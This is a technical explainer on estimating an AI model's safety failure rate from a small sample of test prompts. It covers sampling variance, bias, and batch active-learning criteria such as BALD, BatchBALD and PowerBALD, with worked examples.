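# Choosing a small, diverse set of test prompts to estimate an AI model's failure rate

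## What does it mean to estimate a failure rate from a few hundred prompts?

Developers and independent testers judge an AI model's safety largely by sending it test prompts and grading the responses. One prompt may ask for help with fraud, and another may wrap a request for malware in a story. The model's failure rate is the share of prompts on which it provides the unsafe help. Evaluators often have thousands of candidate prompts but only enough time and money to run and grade a few hundred, so they estimate the failure rate from a sample, much as a polling firm estimates an election result from a thousand voters.

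The pool is the finite set of $N$ candidate prompts. Grading the response to prompt $i$ gives a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The budget, $n$, is the number of prompts the evaluator can run and grade. The failure rate of the pool is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets up the same problem with any measure of error in place of the 0-or-1 label. In active testing, an evaluator chooses which test points to label in order to estimate a fixed model's error with few labels, and uses those labels only to measure the model.

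Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, which changes its label. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small open model, 100 times on each prompt at each temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). It found some failures even at conservative settings, and more as the temperature rose. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, and one graded response is a single draw from it. Strictly, $R$ is the average of those probabilities. If the sample is small relative to the pool and the evaluator runs each prompt once, treating each label as fixed still gives almost the right variance.

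### What a label costs

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) divides the cost of a label into querying, where the system carries out the task, and grading, where a person or a program scores the attempt. If a task has a known answer, a program can grade it, and nearly all the money goes on querying. Querying alone can still be expensive. The paper cites a 2022 figure of $9,337 in usage fees for running one model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. If the conversations have already happened, as when a company reviews its own traffic, the only remaining cost is grading.

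Safety tests tend to be expensive both to run and to grade. Deciding whether a response gave real help to a would-be attacker takes judgment, and in specialised domains it takes an expert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model under different safeguards), reports that the company's policy experts write the specifications for its multi-turn tests and review the transcripts afterwards. In another test, the model works as an agent inside a simulated set of social media platforms and must run a multi-week influence campaign while coping with account bans and rate limits. An evaluator cannot afford ten thousand runs of a test like that. For malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. The repeats average out the luck of a single run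 but don't increase the number of different prompts tested.

### Three different rates

People say "the failure rate" for at least three quantities, and a precise estimate of one can be a poor estimate of another.

The pool rate $R$ is the share of failures among these $N$ prompts. An evaluator could in principle learn it exactly by grading every prompt. Kawano and colleagues argue for this target because it gives the uncertainty a concrete meaning. The true rate is a fixed number, the only randomness is in which prompts the evaluator drew, and a 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated draws. This requires no assumptions about where the pool came from.

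The population rate is the failure rate over all the prompts that might have been in the pool, such as every request for phishing emails that someone could plausibly write. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between pool and population for capability benchmarks. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across a broader population of similar ones. Estimating the population rate from the pool requires an assumption, usually that the pool is roughly a random draw from the population. That assumption is doubtful for a pool that a red team (people paid to attack the model) wrote over a few weeks.

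The deployment rate is the share of real interactions that go wrong once people are using the product. It depends on how often users send each kind of prompt and on everything the company adds to the model. Test pools usually contain a much larger share of difficult prompts than real traffic does. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models were still handling badly, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Failure rates can also differ between products that use the same model. On Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to give a harmless response 5.33% of the time through the bare API. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own standing instructions, it failed 0.47% of the time, about one-eleventh as often.

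Methods for choosing prompts address the pool rate. Better selection from a pool cannot make the pool resemble the world.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Imagine that an evaluator could repeat the whole exercise many times, each time choosing $n$ prompts by the same procedure and computing an estimate $\hat R$. The bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the truth. The variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average, and its square root is the standard error. Mean squared error (MSE) combines the two:

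$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - R)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - \mathbb{E}\hat R)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}\hat R - R\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}.$$

The cross term drops out because $\hat R - \mathbb{E}\hat R$ averages to zero. Researchers can actually run this thought experiment when they know every label in a pool. Liu and colleagues did this on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, drawing 3,000 samples per method and averaging the squared difference between each sample's estimate and the result from grading the full pool.

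Simple random sampling is the baseline for comparing other methods. Every set of $n$ prompts is equally likely to be chosen, and the estimate is the share of failures in the sample. Let $I_i$ equal 1 if the sample includes prompt $i$ and 0 if not, so that $\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i I_i y_i$. Each prompt is selected with probability $n/N$, called its inclusion probability. Averaging over samples gives $\mathbb{E}\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n}{N} y_i = R$, so the estimate is unbiased.

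The variance takes two more facts. Each $I_i$ has variance $\frac{n}{N}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$. Any two of them have a slightly negative covariance, $-\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{n}{N}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$, because a place that one prompt takes is a place another cannot have. Write $p$ for the true rate, so that the pool holds $Np$ failures and $Np(Np-1)$ ordered pairs of failures. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n}{N}\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\left[Np - \frac{Np(Np-1)}{N-1}\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}.$$

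The first factor is the variance of a proportion. The second is the finite-pool correction, which is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the pool. It is zero when $n = N$, because grading every prompt in the pool leaves no sampling error.

Suppose 200 prompts in a pool of 10,000 produce failures, so the true rate is 2%, and an evaluator has the budget to grade a random sample of 200. Then $p(1-p)/n = 0.02 \times 0.98/200 = 0.000098$, the finite-population correction is $9{,}800/9{,}999 \approx 0.98$, and the standard error is 0.98 percentage points, about half the true rate. The expected number of failures is four, but the evaluator could easily see two or six and report a rate of 1% or 3%. If the target is the population rate, the correction no longer applies and the standard error is 0.99 points, almost the same as for the pool. The choice of target matters more when the budget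 is large. Grading all 10,000 prompts would give the pool rate exactly but leave a standard error of 0.14 points on the population rate.

Adding prompts reduces the standard error slowly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns how often models reproduce their training text, rearranges the same formula to show that bringing the standard error down to a fraction $\eta$ of the rate $p$ takes about $(1-p)/(\eta^2 p)$ independent draws. Rarer failures therefore need more draws. At a 2% rate, a standard error of half the rate takes 196 draws, and a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes 4,900, which the finite-pool correction reduces to about 3,290 in a pool of 10,000.

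Estimates from random samples vary, but they are centred on the true failure rate. Careless selection can bias them. Suppose the evaluator's procedure makes each failing prompt twice as likely to be chosen as each passing one, perhaps because colleagues suggested prompts they remembered as troublesome. The expected share of failures in the sample is then $400/10{,}200$, or 3.9%, which is 1.9 points above the true rate of 2%. At $n = 200$ this bias is already larger than the standard error of about 1.4 points. At $n = 2{,}000$ the standard error is less than half a point, but the bias is still 1.9. Kawano and colleagues tested this kind of selection on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users rated every response. They selected responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysed the sample as though it were random. The bias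 persisted as the budget grew, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

Some bias can still be worth accepting if it reduces variance enough. An evaluator who ignored the data and always reported 1.5% would have zero variance and, in the pool above, an MSE of 0.25 squared percentage points, compared with 0.96 for the random sample. But the error is small only because the guess happened to be close to the true rate, and the evaluator could not tell from the data whether it was. A method that accepts bias to reduce variance therefore needs some argument that the bias is small.

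### One reported rate

For its election-integrity test, for example, Anthropic wrote or collected 300 prompts that violate its usage policy on elections, modelled on patterns in real use. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them, plus or minus 0.66%. That percentage corresponds to one failure in 300, and the margin matches the usual 95% formula, about twice the standard error.

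Anthropic graded all 300 prompts, so the pool rate on those prompts has no sampling error. The margin applies only to a wider population of election prompts, and only if the 300 resemble independent draws from it, which variants of a single attack would not. The formula is also inaccurate this close to zero, giving a range of minus 0.33% to 0.99% even though a failure rate can't be negative. An exact binomial interval for one failure in 300 runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

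Claude Opus 5 had no failures on the same test, for a reported pass rate of 100%. A difference of one failure is not enough to rank the two models. Anthropic is also cautious about such gaps. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it described that model's election results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error.

### Predicting failures before grading them

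An evaluator usually knows something about the prompts in advance. Some resemble attacks that worked on last year's model, while others are crude requests that every recent model refuses. A surrogate is a model that uses this knowledge to predict, before grading, how likely each prompt is to produce a failure. It takes little compute to run, and might be a small classifier trained on the text and labels of earlier prompts or a weaker language model that attempts the same tasks.

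A handful of labels is not enough to determine a surrogate's adjustable parameters. The posterior distribution describes how plausible each setting of the parameters is, given the labels so far. Suppose only two settings remain, and they are equally plausible. For prompt A, both settings predict a 50% chance of failure. For prompt B, one setting predicts 10% and the other 90%. The average prediction over the posterior is 50% for both prompts.

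Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a failure with probability $q$ it equals $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, in bits. It is 1 bit at $q = 0.5$, 0.47 bits at $q = 0.1$ or $0.9$, and 0.14 bits at $q = 0.02$. Prompts A and B both have an entropy of 1 bit, but only B's label would help the surrogate distinguish between the two settings. A failure on prompt B raises the plausibility of the second setting from 50% to 90%, while a failure on prompt A changes nothing, because both settings gave it the same probability.

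Mutual information distinguishes the two prompts by subtracting the average of the entropies under each setting from the entropy of the averaged prediction. It is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits for prompt A and $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits for prompt B. The uncertainty about A is pure chance, as with a coin toss, but part of the uncertainty about B comes from not knowing which setting is right, and a label can reduce that part.

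Liu and colleagues use entropy without a posterior over parameters. They have a surrogate, a smaller or weaker language model, answer each benchmark question ten times. They then compute the entropy of its answers, which is zero if all ten agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. If the entropy is high, the stronger model may also be unreliable on that question.

Predictions like these might let an evaluator choose $n$ prompts that estimate the failure rate with a lower MSE than $n$ random ones. Liu and colleagues score each method by the ratio of its MSE to that of uniform random sampling with the same budget. In the pool of 10,000 prompts with a 2% failure rate, a ratio of one half at $n = 200$ would be the same improvement as drawing about 190 more random prompts. A ratio above 1 would mean that the method had a higher MSE than random sampling, even though the evaluator had built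 a surrogate and run it over the whole pool.

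## How does batch active learning choose points that do not repeat one another?

Active learning is a way to train a model with few labels. Researchers start with a large set of unlabelled examples, label the ones they expect to improve the model most, retrain it and choose again. In batch active learning, they label several examples at a time, because retraining after every label is slow and graders can work in parallel. An evaluator can apply the same methods to the surrogate by choosing the prompts whose labels would be most informative about its parameters, but this may not give a precise estimate of the failure rate.

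### Scoring one prompt

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Their aim was to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters as fast as possible. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the labels so far, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its label. The best next prompt is the one whose label lowers the entropy of the posterior by the largest expected amount:

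$$H[\theta \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, \mathcal{D}]\big].$$

This is hard to compute directly. The parameters may number in the thousands, and the evaluator would have to refit the surrogate for each possible label of each candidate, which means 20,000 refits for a pool of 10,000 prompts. But the expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric: the label carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the label. Houlsby and colleagues therefore turned it round:

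$$I(y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{total entropy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy given the parameters}}.$$

Both terms are now entropies of a yes-or-no outcome, and one fitted posterior works for the whole pool. The same subtraction gave 0.53 bits to the prompt with predictions of 10% and 90%. The name refers to that kind of disagreement between settings.

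An older method, maximum entropy sampling, keeps only the first term. Houlsby and colleagues point out that on classification problems it can repeatedly choose points whose labels are mostly noise.

### Why the top scorers repeat one another

Houlsby and colleagues designed BALD to choose one point at a time, updating the model before the next choice. The obvious way to choose a batch is greedy selection, which takes the $b$ prompts with the highest BALD scores. This amounts to scoring a batch by the sum of its members' scores.

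A BALD score depends only on the surrogate's predictions. Suppose the pool contains ten wordings of the same jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Under any setting of its parameters, the surrogate predicts nearly the same chance of failure for all ten. Their scores are therefore nearly equal, and if one ranks first, the other nine come right after it. Greedy selection then uses ten labels on one attack, although the first label may have provided most of the information the other nine could.

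In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly BALD scores go out of date. They trained a classifier on 20 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then added labelled images one at a time, recomputing every score after each addition. The correlation between the original ranking and later ones fell steadily, and it fell fastest among the top scorers. For the top 1% of images, it turned negative after roughly 50 additions. Images that had been the most informative were now among the least informative, because similar images had joined the training set.

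Selecting by frozen scores did less harm later in training. When the researchers froze the scores at 20 labels, accuracy matched one-at-a-time selection for about 20 more images and then fell behind. When they froze the scores at 120 labels, the next 50 choices did as well as choices made with updated scores. An evaluator with a few hundred labels in total, whose surrogate starts with few or no labels from the current model, is probably closer to the first case.

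### Scoring the whole batch

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of separate scores with the information that all the labels jointly give about the parameters:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta) = H[y_1,\dots,y_b] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y_1,\dots,y_b \mid \theta]\big].$$

(The prompts and earlier labels stay in the background to keep the notation short.) The second term simplifies under one assumption, that the labels are independent once the parameters are known. Two labels may still be related, but only because both depend on the same unknown parameters. If someone revealed the parameters, the outcome of one prompt would give no further clue to the outcome of another. The joint entropy given $\theta$ is then a plain sum:

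$$H[y_1,\dots,y_b \mid \theta] = \sum_{i=1}^{b} H[y_i \mid \theta].$$

Most surrogates have this assumption built in, because they predict each prompt separately. Variants of one attack can violate it in reality.

The first term does not split up in this way. A joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies, and equals it only when the labels are independent. Putting the two facts together,

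$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{b} H[y_i] - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y_i \mid \theta]\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{b} I(y_i;\theta).$$

Summed BALD is an upper bound on BatchBALD. The gap between them is the total correlation, $\sum_i H[y_i] - H[y_1,\dots,y_b]$, which measures how much the predicted labels duplicate one another. The gap is zero for a batch of one prompt.

An evaluator has three new prompts, A, A′ and B, and can label two of them. A and A′ are rewordings of the same request and always have the same outcome, which is a failure with probability 0.5. B fails independently of them with probability 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the parameters determine all three outcomes. The expected entropy given the parameters is then zero, so each prompt's score is the entropy of its outcome. A and A′ score 1 bit each, and B scores $-0.3\log_2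 0.3 - 0.7\log_2 0.7 = 0.88$ bits.

| Batch | Summed BALD | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| A and B | 1.88 bits | 1.88 bits |
| A′ and B | 1.88 bits | 1.88 bits |

Summed BALD selects A and its rewording A′, and counts the same bit twice, because knowing the outcome of A makes the outcome of A′ certain. BatchBALD selects B with either A or A′, which are equally good choices, and gains 0.88 bits more than A and A′ would give together.

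Noise in the labels weakens this protection. The label of the earlier prompt, with predictions of 10% and 90%, is worth 0.53 bits. Adding a second prompt with exactly the same predictions raises the total to 0.74 bits, so the copy still adds 0.21. It would rank above an entirely different prompt that added 0.15. In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) built a small classification problem in which the best pair under BatchBALD was the same point twice. They consider this a defect and attribute it to the way BatchBALD mixes uncertainty about the parameters with the randomness of the labels.

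That criticism of BatchBALD is a little too strong. If a model's response varies from run to run, labeling a second, similar prompt helps to separate bad luck from a real weakness, as running one prompt ten times does. But the second prompt takes a place in the batch that could have gone to a part of the pool with no labels.

### Building the batch one prompt at a time

Nobody can score every possible batch. A pool of 10,000 prompts contains about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ different batches of ten. Kirsch and colleagues therefore build the batch step by step:

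1. Start with an empty batch.
2. For each prompt outside the batch, compute the BatchBALD score that the batch would have with that prompt added.
3. Add the prompt that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has $b$ prompts, then grade them all.

This is a greedy algorithm because it never reconsiders a choice. It differs from greedy selection by individual score because step 2 scores each candidate jointly with the prompts already chosen. In the example above, A and A′ tie for first place. Once A is in the batch, A′ would add nothing and B would add 0.88 bits, so B comes next. The evaluator needs no new labels while choosing the batch, since the score averages over the labels possible under the surrogate.

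The algorithm comes with a guarantee because the BatchBALD score is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. Write $F(S)$ for the score of a set of prompts $S$. For any two further prompts $u$ and $v$,

$$F(S\cup\{u\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(S\cup\{u,v\}) - F(S\cup\{v\}).$$

Adding $u$ to the smaller set gains at least as much as adding it to the larger one. The proof uses the same two facts as the upper bound. Given the labels in $S$, the joint entropy of the labels of $u$ and $v$ is at most the sum of their individual entropies, and given the parameters, it equals that sum. The second fact follows from the independence assumption, so the guarantee depends on that assumption too.

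Let $F^*$ be the score of the best possible batch of $b$ prompts. If the evaluator added that entire batch to the current set $S$, the score would reach at least $F^*$, because extra labels never remove information in expectation. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those $b$ prompts must sum to at least $F^* - F(S)$. At least one of them therefore closes $1/b$ of the gap or more, and the algorithm's own choice does at least as well. Each step leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/b$ of the gap, so after $b$ steps

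$$F^* - F(S) \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{b}\Big)^{b} F^* \;\le\; \frac{F^*}{e}.$$

The finished batch has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this for submodular functions in 1978. The guarantee applies to information as the surrogate computes it, so a batch can meet it and still be repetitive if the surrogate is wrong about which prompts are similar.

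### What larger batches cost

The joint entropy is a sum over every combination of labels. With two possible labels per prompt, there are 1,024 combinations for a batch of 10, about a million for 20, and $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ for 200. In their experiments, which had at least ten classes, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal computed the sum exactly for roughly the first four points in a batch and then switched to 10,000 randomly sampled combinations.

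Sampling makes the calculation possible, but it is still slow. Kirsch and colleagues timed the methods in 2021 on a pool of 10,000 points with ten classes. BatchBALD took 566 seconds to choose ten points and 29,984 seconds, more than eight hours, to choose 500. Greedy selection by BALD took 0.2 seconds in both cases. An evaluator who pays experts to grade transcripts might accept eight hours of computing if it saved a few dozen labels.

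The bigger obstacle is estimating joint entropy accurately. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (Kirsch and Gal, 2021) reports that the estimates degrade so quickly that the later points in a batch are essentially picked at random. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) explains that the number of posterior samples needed for good estimates grows exponentially with the batch size.

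In practice, $k$ sampled settings of the parameters stand in for the whole posterior. A set of labels can at most identify which of the $k$ settings is right, which gives at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. With 100 samples, the limit is 6.6 bits. Seven prompts with clear-cut outcomes could provide nearly all of that, after which every remaining prompt appears to add nothing. The evaluator would need $2^{200}$ samples to account for 200 prompts that each add one bit. Choosing smaller batches and updating the surrogate after each one avoids the problem but requires more rounds of grading.

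Kirsch (2023), in *Speeding Up BatchBALD*, and Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, independently tried to shorten the calculation by correcting only for overlaps between pairs. Both methods add up the BALD scores and subtract the mutual information between each pair of labels. On MNIST, Kirsch's version chose ten points in two minutes, compared with 30 minutes for BatchBALD, and the classifier learned just as well.

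In larger batches, the correction subtracts too much. Three copies of a point worth one bit form three overlapping pairs, so the formula gives $3 - 3 = 0$ bits, when the true value is 1. Four copies form six pairs, which gives $4 - 6 = -2$ bits. Kirsch saw scores turn negative as batches grew, until the method ranked uninformative points higher and did worse than random selection.

### Experiments with duplicated images

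The BatchBALD experiments measured how many labels an image classifier needs to reach a given accuracy. They show that the criterion avoids duplicates when choosing training data, but none of them estimated a failure rate.

Kirsch and colleagues created Repeated MNIST to test the effect of duplicates directly. They added two copies of every MNIST training image, then slight random noise to make each copy unique. The classifier started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and received ten more per round. To sample from the posterior, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random part of the neural network and treats each pattern as one setting of the parameters. For BatchBALD, they applied the same patterns to every image, because a joint score makes sense only if all the predictions come from the same settings. They ran each experiment six times and reported medians.

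Greedy selection by BALD did worse than choosing images at random. BatchBALD was unaffected by the copies. A further test measured how many labels each method needed to reach 90% accuracy with different numbers of extra copies. BALD needed 120 labels with no extra copies, 160 with one, 280 with two and 300 with four, while BatchBALD needed about 100 every time.

BatchBALD's advantage over BALD was smaller on data without deliberate duplicates. On ordinary MNIST, with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, while BALD needed 120 and 250. BatchBALD did nearly as well as choosing images one at a time. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs, it reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 BALD needed. On EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters and has 47 classes, BALD failed to beat random selection even with batches of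 five, while BatchBALD beat both.

A red team's pool, full of variations on a few attacks, probably looks more like Repeated MNIST than like CINIC-10. But a noisy copy of a 7 is still a 7, while a small change of wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. A pool with a 2% failure rate is also very unbalanced, and Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal warn that BALD and BatchBALD do not work well when the test data are unbalanced, because both criteria select points for learning about all the classes equally, regardless of how common each one is.

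### The Gaussian case

The sum over combinations disappears if the outcome is a number on a continuous scale, such as a grader's rating of how harmful a response is. Suppose the surrogate's predicted ratings for the batch follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $K$, and each actual rating adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The entropy of a joint Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

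$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\!\Big(\mathbf{I} + \frac{K}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Holzmüller, Zaverkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression*, show that in this setting the step-by-step BatchBALD algorithm is the same as repeatedly adding the point that most increases the determinant.

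A determinant measures volume, and the volume is small when two prompts point in nearly the same direction. Take two prompts whose predicted ratings each have four times the variance of the noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions. The determinant is $5^2 - (4\rho)^2$. The first prompt gives 1.16 bits, and a second adds the same amount if it is uncorrelated with the first, but only 0.54 bits if the correlation is 0.95. An exact copy still adds 0.42 bits, because a second rating averages out some of the noise.

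The amount of computation now grows with the square of the batch size instead of exponentially, so batches of a few hundred points are practical. Holzmüller and colleagues ran 16 rounds of 256 points each on 15 large data sets. Their own method, which groups similar points into clusters and draws from the largest, gave lower average errors than BatchBALD.

An evaluator can build $K$ without access to the surrogate's internals. Kirsch (2023), in *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression*, computes it from the predictions of a small ensemble, using the covariance between the predictions for each pair of points across the ensemble's members. The members can be any models that produce predictions, including random forests. If those predictions are not Gaussian, the formula gives an upper bound on the information, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same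 covariance.

Labels of 0 and 1 are not Gaussian, so Ober and colleagues replace them with the surrogate's predicted probabilities and choose the batch whose probabilities have the covariance matrix with the largest determinant. Replacing the labels removes the noise term, so two identical prompts give a determinant of zero and cannot both be in the batch. The same determinant can define a random draw, called a determinantal point process, in which similar items rarely appear together.

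In five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this method was faster than BatchBALD and gave a more accurate classifier at batch sizes of 10 and 50. It also depends on the number of posterior samples. If the batch is as large as the number of samples, the estimated determinant is zero for every batch, so Ober and colleagues have to adjust the matrix statistically before using it.

### Drawing at random from powered scores

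Kirsch and Gal proposed a much cheaper way to break up clusters of top scorers, which they call PowerBALD. It computes the ordinary BALD score $s_i$ of each prompt, raises it to a power $\beta$, and draws the batch at random without replacement, with probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{s_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j s_j^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is simple random sampling, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches greedy selection. The later paper by Kirsch and colleagues justifies the randomness on the grounds that current scores imperfectly predict the scores after a few more labels, so it makes sense to add noise before ranking. If the noise added to the logarithm of each score follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, then taking the top $b$ noisy scores is mathematically identical to the random draw above.

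PowerBALD never compares one prompt with another. In the example of A, A′ and B, with $\beta = 1$, it draws the redundant pair 37% of the time, slightly more than the one in three expected by chance. It makes a batch more diverse only by drawing prompts from the rest of the pool along with those from a cluster. Suppose 500 variants of one attack score 1 bit each and the other 9,500 prompts score 0.2. Greedy selection of 200 prompts would take only variants. PowerBALD with $\beta = 1$ would take about 40 variants, compared with ten under simple random sampling. With $\beta = 8$, almost all the prompts it took would be variants.

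PowerBALD has nevertheless done well in small tests. Kirsch and Gal found that, with $\beta = 8$, it beat BatchBALD on a version of MNIST with two copies of each image. In the later paper, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues used four copies and compared PowerBALD in batches of ten with BatchBALD in batches of five, because BatchBALD took too long with larger batches. PowerBALD did almost as well as BatchBALD at $\beta = 1$ and better at $\beta = 8$, a value they had tuned. It also clearly beat greedy selection and took no longer, and it beat greedy selection again on a set of traffic-camera images with many natural near-duplicates. They concluded that there was no reason to keep using greedy selection, and in the journal version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), they asked when the slower batch methods are worth the extra computation.

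Rubashevskii and colleagues, a separate group, also found that PowerBALD outperformed BatchBALD on ordinary MNIST, in batches of 10 and 20 and with two ways of sampling the posterior. On Repeated MNIST with four copies, PowerBALD and a powered version of their own pairwise method did best, and BatchBALD was too slow to run with large batches.

These tests rely heavily on handwritten digits. Hu and Mussmann compared methods on a wider range of data, with 11 datasets of tables, text and images, using a simple Bayesian classifier that took its inputs from large pretrained models. A surrogate for test prompts might well have the same design. Sampling from noisy scores was less effective in their comparison unless they tuned the amount of noise. Tuning is rarely possible in practice, because each value of $\beta$ gives a different set of prompts and the evaluator would have to label them all.

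Hu and Mussmann's own method did better. It picks one point, draws a made-up label for it from the surrogate's predictions, updates the surrogate as though the label were real, and then picks the next. Several copies of the surrogate run in parallel with different made-up labels, and each choice maximises the average score across them. This accounts for overlap between points without computing a large joint entropy. Hu and Mussmann also replaced BALD with a criterion that targets predictions on a chosen set of points instead of the surrogate's parameters.

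## Is information about the surrogate the same as information about the failure rate?

The two kinds of information are different. BatchBALD selects prompts for their information about all of the surrogate's parameters, while the failure rate is a single average over the pool. A label can greatly improve the surrogate but barely reduce uncertainty about that average. For a Gaussian surrogate, both kinds of information have exact formulas, so we can calculate how much they differ.

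### The variance of the pool average

Let $f_i$ be the average score prompt $i$ would get over many runs. As before, the surrogate models these scores as jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix $K$, and each graded run adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The target is the pool average $R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i$. If the scores are failure probabilities, $R$ is the failure rate, and the Gaussian is only an approximation because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

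Write $T = \sum_i f_i$ for the pool total and $c_i$ for the covariance between $f_i$ and $T$, which is the sum of row $i$ of $K$. After grading a set $S$, the evaluator can start from the predicted total and add a weighted sum of the surprises, meaning the gaps between observed and predicted scores. With weights $a$, the error of that estimate has variance

$$\mathbf{1}^\top K\mathbf{1} - 2a^\top c_S + a^\top (K_{SS}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})\,a ,$$

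where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that $\mathbf{1}^\top K\mathbf{1}$ is the sum of every entry in $K$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights, $a = (K_{SS}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}c_S$. Substituting them and dividing by $N^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid y_S) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big[\mathbf{1}^\top K\mathbf{1} - c_S^\top (K_{SS}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1} c_S\Big].$$

For Gaussian scores, no other way of using the labels gives a more accurate estimate, so this is the posterior variance. BatchBALD's score for the same set is $\frac12\log\det(\mathbf{I}+K_{SS}/\sigma^2)$, which includes the covariances among the chosen prompts but no information about the rest of the pool. The posterior variance also depends on $c_S$, which measures how strongly each chosen prompt covaries with the pool as a whole.

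Grading a single prompt $v$ reduces the variance of the total by $c_v^2/(K_{vv}+\sigma^2)$. Neither formula depends on the labels, so the evaluator can plan a whole batch before grading anything.

### A pool where the goals conflict

A pool contains 90 variants of one attack and 10 prompts unrelated to the attack or to one another. The 90 have score variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.9. The 10 have variance 2, perhaps because nobody has tried anything like them before. The noise variance is 0.5. The variance of the pool total is

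$$90 + 90\times 89\times 0.9 + 10\times 2 = 7{,}319 .$$

One unrelated prompt gives an information gain of $\frac12\ln(1+2/0.5) = 0.80$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and one of the 90 variants gives $\frac12\ln(1+1/0.5) = 0.55$ nats. BALD therefore ranks the unrelated prompt first.

A variant has covariance $1 + 89\times 0.9 = 81.1$ with the total, so grading it removes $81.1^2/1.5 \approx 4{,}385$ of the 7,319 units of variance. An unrelated prompt covaries only with itself, so grading it removes $2^2/2.5 = 1.6$ units.

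A larger batch does not correct the mistake. The information from the ten unrelated prompts doesn't overlap, so each still adds 0.80 nats, and BatchBALD selects all ten before any variant. Together they remove 16 units, and the standard error of the pool average falls only from 0.856 to 0.855, whereas ten variants would lower it to 0.22.

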